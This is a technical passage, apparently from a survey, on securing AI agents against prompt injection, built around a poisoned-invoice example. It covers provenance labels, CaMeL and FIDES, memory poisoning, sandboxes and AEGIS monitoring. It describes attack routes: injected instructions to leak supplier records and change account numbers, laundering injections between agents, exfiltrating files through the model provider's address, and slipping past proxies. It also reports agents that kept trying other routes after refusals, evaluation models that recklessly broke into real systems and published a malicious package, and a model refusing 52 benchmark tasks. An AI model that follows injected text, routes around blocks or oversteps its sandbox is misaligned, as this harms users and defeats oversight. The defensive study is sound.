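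*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general way to write such rules. Its system, FORGE, keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others, and rules can refer to anything in the graph. For example, a rule might block a protected call unless the call's history contains an approval, or block an outgoing email that depends on both a stranger's document and a confidential file.

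Whoever writes the policy still has to anticipate dangerous combinations of tool calls. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested this by inserting the attacker's call directly into the agent's run, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Across AgentDojo's four domains, eighteen attacks succeeded, four of them because the policy had no rule for that combination of calls.

### Approval fatigue

The invoice policy sends its hardest decisions to a clerk, but good evidence now supports NIST's warning about reflexive approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early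 in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's checking model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its product, but neither fact easily explains the decline within a session.

Many users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

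Letting people write their own rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes exceeded its task. Those who set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" blocked about 20 percentage points less of this overreach than those who reviewed each action. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked about an action outside its task, they approved it two thirds of the time.

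Better approval prompts seem to help. In a study of 80 volunteers by Hossain and colleagues, those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Those shown the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%. Those shown a version that stated the combined effect of those steps approved 24.2%, though with 20 people per group, the drop from 32.5% could be chance. This last group took about twice as long over each decision as the group with the ordinary prompt and refused slightly more legitimate requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. One software practitioner in that study described an agent that kept trying other routes after several refusals. Claude Code limits this by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

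The other remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and argues that asking about more actions can make a system less safe, though it bases this on modelling rather than tests on people. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests that people exercise judgement when a decision seems worth the effort.

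The manufacturer can keep the number of requests low. If one in ten of its 400 suppliers changes banks each year, the clerk will receive about 40 genuine requests to change an account number, less than one a week, and will have time to phone each supplier. To check that the clerk does phone, the manufacturer can occasionally plant a false request, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests, and use software to block the change if the clerk approves it. Each request should also show the clerk where the new account number came from, which is possible only if the manufacturer's software has tracked the agent's data.

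## Tracking where an agent's data came from

To show the clerk where a new account number came from, the manufacturer's software must put a provenance label on each piece of data the agent reads, recording its source and who may see it. The label must follow the data as the agent copies and combines it. Computer scientists have worked on this since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. The decision point can also use the labels to refuse a tool call that a stranger's text influenced, even if the call looks normal.

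### Two labels and the rules for using them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written the data and "trusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

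Software can't reliably trace which sentences in a model's input led to a particular output, so it gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. After the model reads a single untrusted email, all later output in that session is labeled untrusted.

Two rules then govern tool calls. The decision rule prevents untrusted text from determining a consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion. The reader rule stops data from reaching people who aren't allowed to read it. The formal version below, in simplified notation, follows *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

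```
I(x)   integrity of x: T (trusted) or U (untrusted)
R(x)   the set of people who may read x

Combining: when the agent makes z from x and y,
    I(z) = T if I(x) = T and I(y) = T, otherwise U
    R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Decision rule: allow a consequential call only if
    I(c) = T, where c is everything the model had read
              when it chose the call, and
    I(a) = T for each argument a that the policy marks as sensitive

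Reader rule: allow the call send(P, d) only if
    P ⊆ R(d), where P is the set of recipients and d is the data
```

For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues allow a call if the decision to make it rests only on trusted text or if every recipient is already entitled to read the data. The first rule lets a user share a private file with someone new. The second lets an agent that has read untrusted text still write to people on the file's list of readers. An injection could make the agent send a colleague a pointless message, but not leak the file to an outsider.

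The table below applies the rules to the poisoned invoice, assuming the manufacturer has no other policy and uses one model for all the work. "Staff" means the accounts staff, and "supplier" means the genuine supplier on the order.

| Step | Label on the data | Label on the session afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the company's instructions and the order | Trusted; staff and supplier | Trusted; staff and supplier | None needed |
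| Open the invoice | Untrusted; staff and supplier | Untrusted; staff and supplier | Allow, since reading changes nothing |
| Retrieve all 400 supplier records, as the injection demands | Trusted; staff only | Untrusted; staff only | Allow |
| Change the supplier's account number | | No change | Refuse: untrusted text may have chosen the call |
| Email the records to the outside address | | No change | Refuse: fails both rules |
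| Pay the order to the account on file | | No change | Refuse: untrusted text may have chosen the call |
| Email the supplier an acknowledgement | | No change | Refuse: fails both rules |

The labels stop the theft and the leak without anyone having to recognise the injection. But they also stop the genuine payment, because the model had read the invoice before it asked to pay. They even block the acknowledgement, because the model has read 399 other suppliers' records and its output might contain something from them.

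### Separating planning from reading

The manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the invoice's text away from the model that chooses the actions. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the design as a planning model that can use tools but never receives untrusted data, which goes instead to a reading model that has no tools. The planning model refers to the invoice only by a name, such as `invoice`. When it needs a fact from the invoice, it sends a question to the reading model, and the software stores the answer under another name. The planning model can then pass the answer to a tool without reading it.

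CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds labels to this design. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter made of ordinary code then runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches a record of sources and permitted readers to every value, and checks those records against the company's policies before each call. A program for the invoice might look like this:

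```
invoice  = read_inbox(message)
total    = reading_model("What total does this ask for?", invoice)
new_bank = reading_model("Does it announce a new account? Yes or no.", invoice)
record   = look_up_supplier(order.supplier)

if total == order.unpaid and new_bank == "no":
    schedule_payment(order.supplier, record.account, order.unpaid)
    send_email(record.email, "We have scheduled your payment.")
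else:
    ask_clerk(order, invoice)
```

The injected text reaches only the reading model, where it can at most cause two wrong answers. The account, the email address and the amount come from the manufacturer's own records. The program contains no code that changes an account number or retrieves 400 suppliers, and the invoice cannot add such code. The attacker can influence only whether the program pays the real supplier or asks the clerk.

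### What CaMeL costs in completed work

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. The attacker was a language model that rewrote its injections over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback.

| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
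|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 34.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

The completion figures are for runs without an attack. CaMeL stopped every attack on the banking and Slack tasks, and the few attacks that succeeded were all on travel tasks. But on four of the five models, it reduced task completion more than any of the other nine defences.

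Filters that look for suspicious wording cost less on some models, but they did badly against rewritten attacks. PIGuard, for example, blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Rewording an attack doesn't help much against CaMeL, because it gives an email from a stranger the same label whatever the email says.

These are mostly small, cheap models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones in multi-agent systems, with each agent running CaMeL without any policies beyond the fixed program. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, task completion fell from 86.6% to 73.2% with GPT-5.5 and from 78.4% to 38.1% with the older GPT-4.1. With Claude Fable 5 it fell from 91.1% to 84.4%, excluding 52 of the 97 tasks, which the model refused to do, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On a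 benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost about 5 points and Fable 5 lost 21. Stronger models tend to lose less performance with CaMeL, but not always.

GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks in this test without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL would have lowered its task completion by 13 points and stopped no additional attacks. The benefit of CaMeL with this model is protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. That benefit is real, since human attackers in the competition that Dziemian described got through to every frontier model, but these figures don't measure it.

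Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a program before it received any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can make an extra call, while CaMeL's program can only follow the branches it already has. In several maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued with the wrong data. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool description.

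The invoice agent should lose less than a general assistant, because its job hardly varies. The manufacturer's staff could even write and test the program once by hand and leave out the planning model.

### FIDES and planning one step at a time

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system whose planning model chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole plan in advance. After each call, the software compares the label on the result with the label on the session. It substitutes variable names for only the parts that would make the session untrusted, so the planning model might see an email's date but not its body. The planning model can pass a hidden variable to a tool or have the reading model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, which makes the session untrusted from then on.

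Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planning model has the reading model answer yes or no, and opens only that answer. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without opening it. FIDES includes the type of each answer in its label. A policy can therefore accept a yes-or-no answer, which gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, and still reject free text.

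The tests used AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and the injections named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. Without label checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planning model could still open hidden text and act on it. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real breach.

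| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text lets the agent complete some, but far from all, of the tasks that label checks block. It didn't help GPT-4o with the travel tasks, because many of the travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted session and the hidden variables only made the tasks harder. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

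The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels, which were easy to get right in the test because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A real company has to work out for itself which fields outsiders can write to, and an attacker needs only one field that the company has missed.

### Counting approvals as well as tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, argue that completion rates make these systems look worse than they are. The systems are usually compared with an agent that may do anything unsupervised, but many real agents must ask a person before each consequential action. An agent with labels must ask only when a call breaks a rule. They therefore also counted approvals and built a successor to FIDES called Prudentia, whose planning model is given the labels and policies so it can take them into account.

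With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed in each of five runs. FIDES needed 18.8, and Prudentia needed slightly fewer. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, with similar completion rates.

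On WASP, a benchmark that uses copies of GitLab and Reddit, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and took about as many turns as the ordinary agent. However, these tasks were easy for Prudentia because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, which never required the planning model to read what strangers had written.

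Prudentia avoids some approvals through endorsement, which lets a person mark untrusted data as trusted. If a user asks the agent to carry out a ten-item to-do list from an email, endorsing the email once replaces ten separate approvals. But if the email contains an injection, endorsing the email also marks the injection as trusted, and the agent can then act on it without asking again. The evaluation assumed that people would catch malicious requests, which looks optimistic given Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

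Endorsement is safer when it covers something small that software can check. The invoice program already relies on endorsement. Ordinary software finds the order using the number printed on the invoice, so under a strict reading of the combining rule, the order and everything looked up from it should be untrusted. The manufacturer can reasonably endorse an order number that matches an open order, because the attacker then controls only which genuine debt gets paid, but endorsing the entire invoice would bring back the original problem.

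### Where the guarantees stop

If the labels and policies are right, untrusted text can't add a step to a CaMeL program or choose a consequential call in FIDES, but it can still corrupt the content of an answer. When a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of them may contain an instruction for the reading model to return an empty summary, and the agent will deliver it. A company could require the text of every message the agent sends to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside emails.

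Untrusted text can also determine which of the program's existing steps run. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found that a fake button could lead the agent down a dangerous path that its own plan allowed. Both branches of the invoice program are safe, but whoever writes or reviews a program should assume that an attacker can pick any branch that depends on outside data.

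FIDES prevents the agent from copying a secret into a message, but the agent's choice of actions can still reveal something about the secret. If an agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is above a certain level, the supplier learns about the balance from whether the email arrives. Costa and colleagues accept this, because preventing it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. Garby, Gordon and Sands object in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that such leaks can be efficient in systems where text so easily turns into action. Their stricter guarantee, as Peters-Gill and colleagues explain it, is that changing the untrusted input must not change the probabilities of the agent's actions and outputs, except by preventing the agent from finishing. Most useful programs that read outside data would fail this test, including the invoice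 program, which uses the invoice's total to help decide whether to pay.

They also found a flaw in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. Suppose a program sets `approved` to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the invoice contains a certain phrase. When the phrase is absent, `approved` keeps its trusted label, even though the invoice determined its value. The interpreter can be fixed, but until it is, a policy that relies on such a label may let a bad call through.

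Labels also tend to spread. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), describe a "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. They suggest using labels that estimate how much a source contributed to an output, and treating data with an authenticated origin, such as signed documentation, more leniently. Costa and colleagues mention identifying which messages influenced an answer and regenerating it from those alone. The re-runs that Zhang and colleagues use to test what caused a call could provide similar evidence, but an estimate of influence gives a weaker guarantee than a rule that assumes every input influenced the output.

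*Language-Based Agent Control* reduces the spread by giving a sub-agent its own label, so the main agent's label stays clean when the sub-agent reads an untrusted website. The sub-agent may keep using tools as long as it writes nothing to places that require the user's authority. This is more flexible than denying all tools to the model that reads untrusted data, because many tools are harmless in an untrusted session.

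### Instructions that the user wants followed

Some tasks require the agent to obey text it finds. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file of notices from the user's landlord and follow its instructions precisely. Labels can't help the agent distinguish a real rent increase from one an attacker has inserted, since both come from the same file. FIDES refuses to act on the file, and for this reason Costa and colleagues count many of its failures on banking tasks as intended. They classify about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

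Ma and colleagues found that these tasks are also the most dangerous without a defence. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action entirely to outside content, compared with 43.3% when the request specified everything. A person has to decide what the agent may do in these tasks, preferably by reviewing each action and seeing where it came from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest building approval prompts from the labels, since an attacker can write a persuasive invoice but can't change the label that the software puts on it.

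Ma and some of the same colleagues built ROPE, a less restrictive system that accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 59.6% of tasks, versus 26.3% for CaMeL, but 4.4% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. None of the successful attacks were in banking, where the sensitive arguments are easy to identify.

### Losing the label between agents

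A label stops protecting data once the data moves to a system that doesn't keep the label. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent had a database agent fetch details of job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database had no effect on the programs of the coordinating and database agents. But the coordinating agent put the summary inside its instructions to the messaging agent, which treats such instructions as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore treated the injected text as a trusted request and added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

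They call this boundary laundering, and prove that any such system of two or more agents is vulnerable to it if some tool returns untrusted data and users can freely combine the tools. Their remedy splits each request between agents into a message, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate to zero, from 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by a further 7 points, to 66.0%, and left Fable 5's unchanged.

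If the invoice agent asks a sub-agent to check a postal address, it should pass the address as a variable, because an address copied into the request could bring an injection with it.

### Memory poisoning

An agent with long-term memory can lose labels in the same way between sessions. Suppose it reads the poisoned invoice in January and saves a note that the supplier has moved to a new account. If the memory stores only text, the agent will find the note in February and treat it as something it established itself. The invoice may be gone by then, and nothing in the February session looks like an attack.

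Getting false entries into an agent's memory can be easy. Chu cites an attack called MINJA in which the attacker has no access to the memory and only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries. In 98.2% of attempts, this planted the intended entry. That figure doesn't measure later harm, but other work in the survey shows that such entries can redirect an agent's actions in other tasks. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that develop over several sessions, so the results for CaMeL and FIDES indicate little about how well labels work on memory.

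The rules extend to memory with little change. In Costa and colleagues' design, anything a tool writes to storage takes the combined label of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. If saving a note is a tool call, the January note is labeled untrusted when it is saved and keeps that label when it is read back. In February the software hides the note from the planning model, and the payment goes to the account on file. The supplier database needs the same treatment. A new account number should stay untrusted until the clerk has phoned the supplier, and the payment rule should require a trusted number.

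A company could also treat saving a note as a consequential action and refuse it whenever the session is untrusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists memory updates, alongside privileged tool calls, among the things that untrusted data should not influence without authorisation. Refusing is safer, but an assistant that reads email all day would remember almost nothing. Saving notes with their labels keeps more of the memory usable.

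The invoice agent can do without a memory, but a general assistant needs one. Many agents condense old sessions into one running summary, so a single untrusted email makes the whole summary untrusted. If the agent stores each fact separately, with its own label and source, one bad entry doesn't affect the rest, and a person can endorse the few facts that need to be trusted. If staff later discover a poisoned document, they can also use the recorded sources to find and delete every note the agent derived from it, including notes from sessions that nobody had reason to suspect.

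## Isolation, runtime monitoring and containment

Policy checks and provenance labels work only if the agent cannot bypass them. Suppose the manufacturer lets its invoice agent run scripts, perhaps to extract figures from a PDF. A hijacked agent could then use a script to search the machine for passwords or connect directly to the attacker's server. The enforcement point would have approved only the call to run the script, and its rules for emails and payments would not cover what the script did next. The manufacturer therefore also needs to limit what the agent's machine can reach, and to detect and stop an agent that misbehaves there.

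### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network connections the code inside it can use. A container, the lightest common kind, shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let code escape. A tool called gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of the container's requests before they reach the kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but Anthropic warns in the deployment guide for its coding agent that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the quality of the software that runs it. Lightweight virtual machines can start in under 125 milliseconds, so the manufacturer could process each invoice in a new one and destroy it afterwards, along with any files an injection had left there.

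The sandbox should also block all outbound traffic except through a proxy that forwards it only to a short list of destinations. The invoice agent's list would contain the supplier database, the payment system, the mail server and its model provider.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, which the agent did in 24 of 25 runs. This was a direct injection. The model's defences rely heavily on what the user wants, so they did not flag an instruction that the user had pasted in. A block on unlisted destinations would have stopped the credentials from leaving, regardless of what the model did.

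Isolation can also reduce approval fatigue. When Anthropic gave its coding agent a sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder and denied network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

However, code in the sandbox may be able to bypass a list of permitted destinations. Many proxies check only the hostname that the program supplies and don't decrypt the traffic, so the code could name a permitted host and connect to a different one. A proxy that decrypts and inspects each request prevents this, but the company must then install its own certificate in every sandbox.

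### A broker that holds the secrets

A hijacked agent can't reveal keys it doesn't hold. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system for automating software projects in which the agent's container holds no secrets. One separate container holds the keys to the agent's tools, and another holds the key to the model provider. The agent sends requests without a key, and a broker in the relevant container adds the key and forwards them. The keys never enter the model's context, so an injected instruction to print or email them fails.

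But a hijacked agent can still use the broker to make authenticated requests. GitHub therefore also holds the agent's changes in a buffer while it runs, though the agent can still read the project. After the agent exits, ordinary code checks that each change is of a permitted type, limits the number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted links.

The manufacturer could hold payments and changes to supplier records in the same way until the agent has finished processing the invoice. The attacker would then gain nothing by acting quickly, and a monitor would have time to raise an alarm before any money moved.

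### Data leaving through the connection to the model provider

An agent can't work without its model, so the model provider's address has to be on the list of permitted destinations. An outside report to Anthropic showed how an attacker could exploit this in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because it went to a permitted address, so the files ended up in the attacker's account even though the sandbox had worked as designed.

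Anthropic now regards each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because it permits everything the services at that address can do. The company added a proxy to the virtual machine, and the proxy accepts only requests carrying that machine's own token. The check has to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request with the attacker's key from one sent by any other customer.

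The manufacturer's mail server presents the same problem, since it will forward a message to any address. The rule that the agent may email only the supplier on the order prevents leaks better than the network list does.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) raises the wider concern that a hijacked agent could put confidential data into its ordinary prompts, which travel encrypted to an approved address. Checking the token wouldn't stop this, because the token is genuine. But this method is less useful to the attacker, who would need some way to read the manufacturer's account or the provider's records.

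### Testing the isolation before relying on it

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were attempting hacking exercises that the testers had given them, and nobody had injected instructions. The incidents are relevant here because the isolation had failed without anyone noticing.

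In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a machine in a fictional scenario. It had internet access, although the prompt stated that it did not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the partner that built the test environments. Neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, although the earliest incident found so far dates from January. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

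Anthropic initially called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In its September assessment, it was more critical of the models, finding that they had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. It also asks them to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet, because a false statement about its surroundings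 can lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

The manufacturer can do a simple version of this before each batch of invoices. A small program inside the sandbox tries to reach several outside addresses that should be blocked, and if any attempt succeeds, the agent doesn't start. The test covers only the routes it tries, but even a basic check might have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

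Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies often run security software on their machines to detect suspicious activity, but it can't inspect activity inside a virtual machine, so Claude Cowork appears as a single opaque process. Administrators can retrieve its event logs later, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### How AEGIS monitors a running agent

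Li and colleagues built AEGIS to monitor agents on research supercomputers that run many users' jobs at once. They focus on authorised agents that have been hijacked, so AEGIS verifies an agent's behaviour as well as its identity, which they call behavioural attestation.

Each agent in AEGIS starts with a constraint profile, which lists the files it may open, the network destinations and tools it may use, and how much data it may read or send. The profile also limits running time and memory, and specifies whether the agent may share data with other agents or projects. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model infer it from the task description, although Li and colleagues advise human review where security matters most. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

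The evidence comes from system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data. A collector on each machine records six kinds of system call through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. This catches activity that an agent's own log can miss, such as a script that starts a second program and exits. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used similar evidence to reconstruct a chain of events missing from the application's log, and its monitor slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

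Every second, the AEGIS collector sends a signed bundle of evidence to a central verifier. The bundle lists the files accessed, the amount of data moved and a hash of the agent's process state. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile, grades any violation and records the verdict in a tamper-evident log. It also challenges the collectors at random times, so that none can delay its reports unnoticed.

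The verifier combines evidence from all the agents on the cluster. One hijacked agent might copy confidential data into a shared folder and another might pick it up and send it out, even though each agent looks normal by itself. If an agent reads from a location where another agent has recently written, the verifier raises an alert, unless the profiles allow the two to share data.

AEGIS then responds in one of four grades, through the software that schedules jobs on the cluster:

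| Violation | Containment | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Limit its processor time and memory | Everything, but more slowly |
| Moderate | Withdraw its access to shared files | Compute and use the network |
| Severe | Suspend the job | Nothing until someone resumes it |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials | Nothing; a new job needs new credentials |

### AEGIS against four attacks

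Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one machine with four kinds of attack, three times each. It detected all four in every trial.

| Attack | Median time to detection | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a file on shared storage | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes |
| Instructions returned by a compromised tool | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes |
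| Two agents passing data through a shared location | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes |

The detection times follow almost entirely from the set-up. Evidence went out once a second and the attacks began midway through a second, so detection took half a second. Detection took 5 seconds with evidence every 10 seconds, and about 50 milliseconds with evidence every tenth of a second. Sending evidence more often takes more computing, but the verifier used only about 0.04% of processor time at the one-second setting.

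The small byte counts are not very reassuring, because the attacks had little data to send. Li and colleagues also ran scripted versions of the same four attacks. For three of them, the total amount stolen in the scripted version equals the amount sent before detection in these runs, so the data had probably all gone by the time the alarm was raised. An ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second can send about 6 megabytes in half a second, and the manufacturer's 400 supplier records would probably fit in about 100 kilobytes. Suspending the job after detection takes further time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS contains an attack after its first step but doesn't prevent that step.

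AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 legitimate actions in six scripted workflows, some of them designed to come close to the limits. This is encouraging, but with only 42 actions, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, an agent taking 200 actions a day would set off about 14 false alarms a day.

A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two of the same four scripted attacks, and a monitor that examined each agent separately detected none. Li and colleagues chose the attacks and built these comparison systems themselves, so the ranking could change with someone else's attacks.

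AEGIS would also miss half of the invoice attack, the change to the supplier's account number. The system calls would show the usual program sending a few hundred bytes to the usual database, exactly as if the agent were correcting a postal address. Catching the change requires a check on the tool call itself, which has a separate field for the account number. A volume limit might catch the other half, in which the agent downloads all 400 records.

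### Adding known attack patterns to the constraints

AEGIS has an optional layer that scans tool outputs and messages between agents for signatures, which are patterns found in known injections. In the scripted tests, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks when it ran without signatures. Adding signatures let it also catch the fourth, which came through a compromised tool.

Combining constraints with signature scanning should help, because an attack then has to get past both. A constraint stops a forbidden action however the attacker words the instruction, but it allows harmful actions that fall within the profile. Signature scanning can flag an injection before the agent acts, even if the injection asks only for permitted actions, though an attacker can reword the text to avoid a match. Scanning also takes little compute.

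Four attacks are too few to show how large the benefit is, though, because the improvement from 75% to 100% is a single attack. Li and colleagues also switched off the volume limits, the detection of sensitive files and the comparison across agents, one at a time. Each time, AEGIS missed only the attack that matched the missing check. This confirms that each check works, but it is little evidence of how many real attacks would satisfy the constraints and still match a known pattern. In the trials on the real machine, the rules on sensitive files and outgoing data exposed the compromised tool.

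The tests also didn't include attacks reworded to avoid the signatures, the method Ma and colleagues used to get past text filters. A convincing study of the combination would need hundreds of attacks, written and reworded by people who hadn't built the system. It would also need to count how many ordinary documents the signatures flag by mistake.

### Running a command before committing to it

A monitor can check what an agent's command did before the effects become permanent. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of a coding agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It records the system calls to find out what the command did, then checks the result against a policy. If the policy allows it, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

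Tether also carries labels from file to file. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report now carries the inventory's label.

Tether's test was much larger than AEGIS's and used recorded runs from two existing benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attack runs within its scope and wrongly blocked something in 74 of 1,590 legitimate runs (4.7%). Most of those false alarms came from agents editing protected files that the task hadn't mentioned. Others came from broad text searches that opened every file on the machine, including secret ones. Claude Code's model-based checker, in its default configuration, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and raised false alarms in 9.7% of legitimate runs.

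The 344 runs exclude attacks that used databases or background processes, and attacks that did harm only through the meaning of what the agent wrote. Tether can block all database access as a precaution, but the invoice agent couldn't work under that rule.

### Decoy tools and planted credentials

A company can also set traps that no legitimate task would touch. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds three fake tools to an agent's list, with names that suggest exporting all user data or opening an administrator's console. The tools only return an error and raise an alarm. AgentShield also plants five fake credentials where a snooping agent might find them, and checks whether any of them appear in a tool call. A third layer compares account numbers, email domains and web addresses with a list of approved values. Together the checks add less than 50 milliseconds per call.

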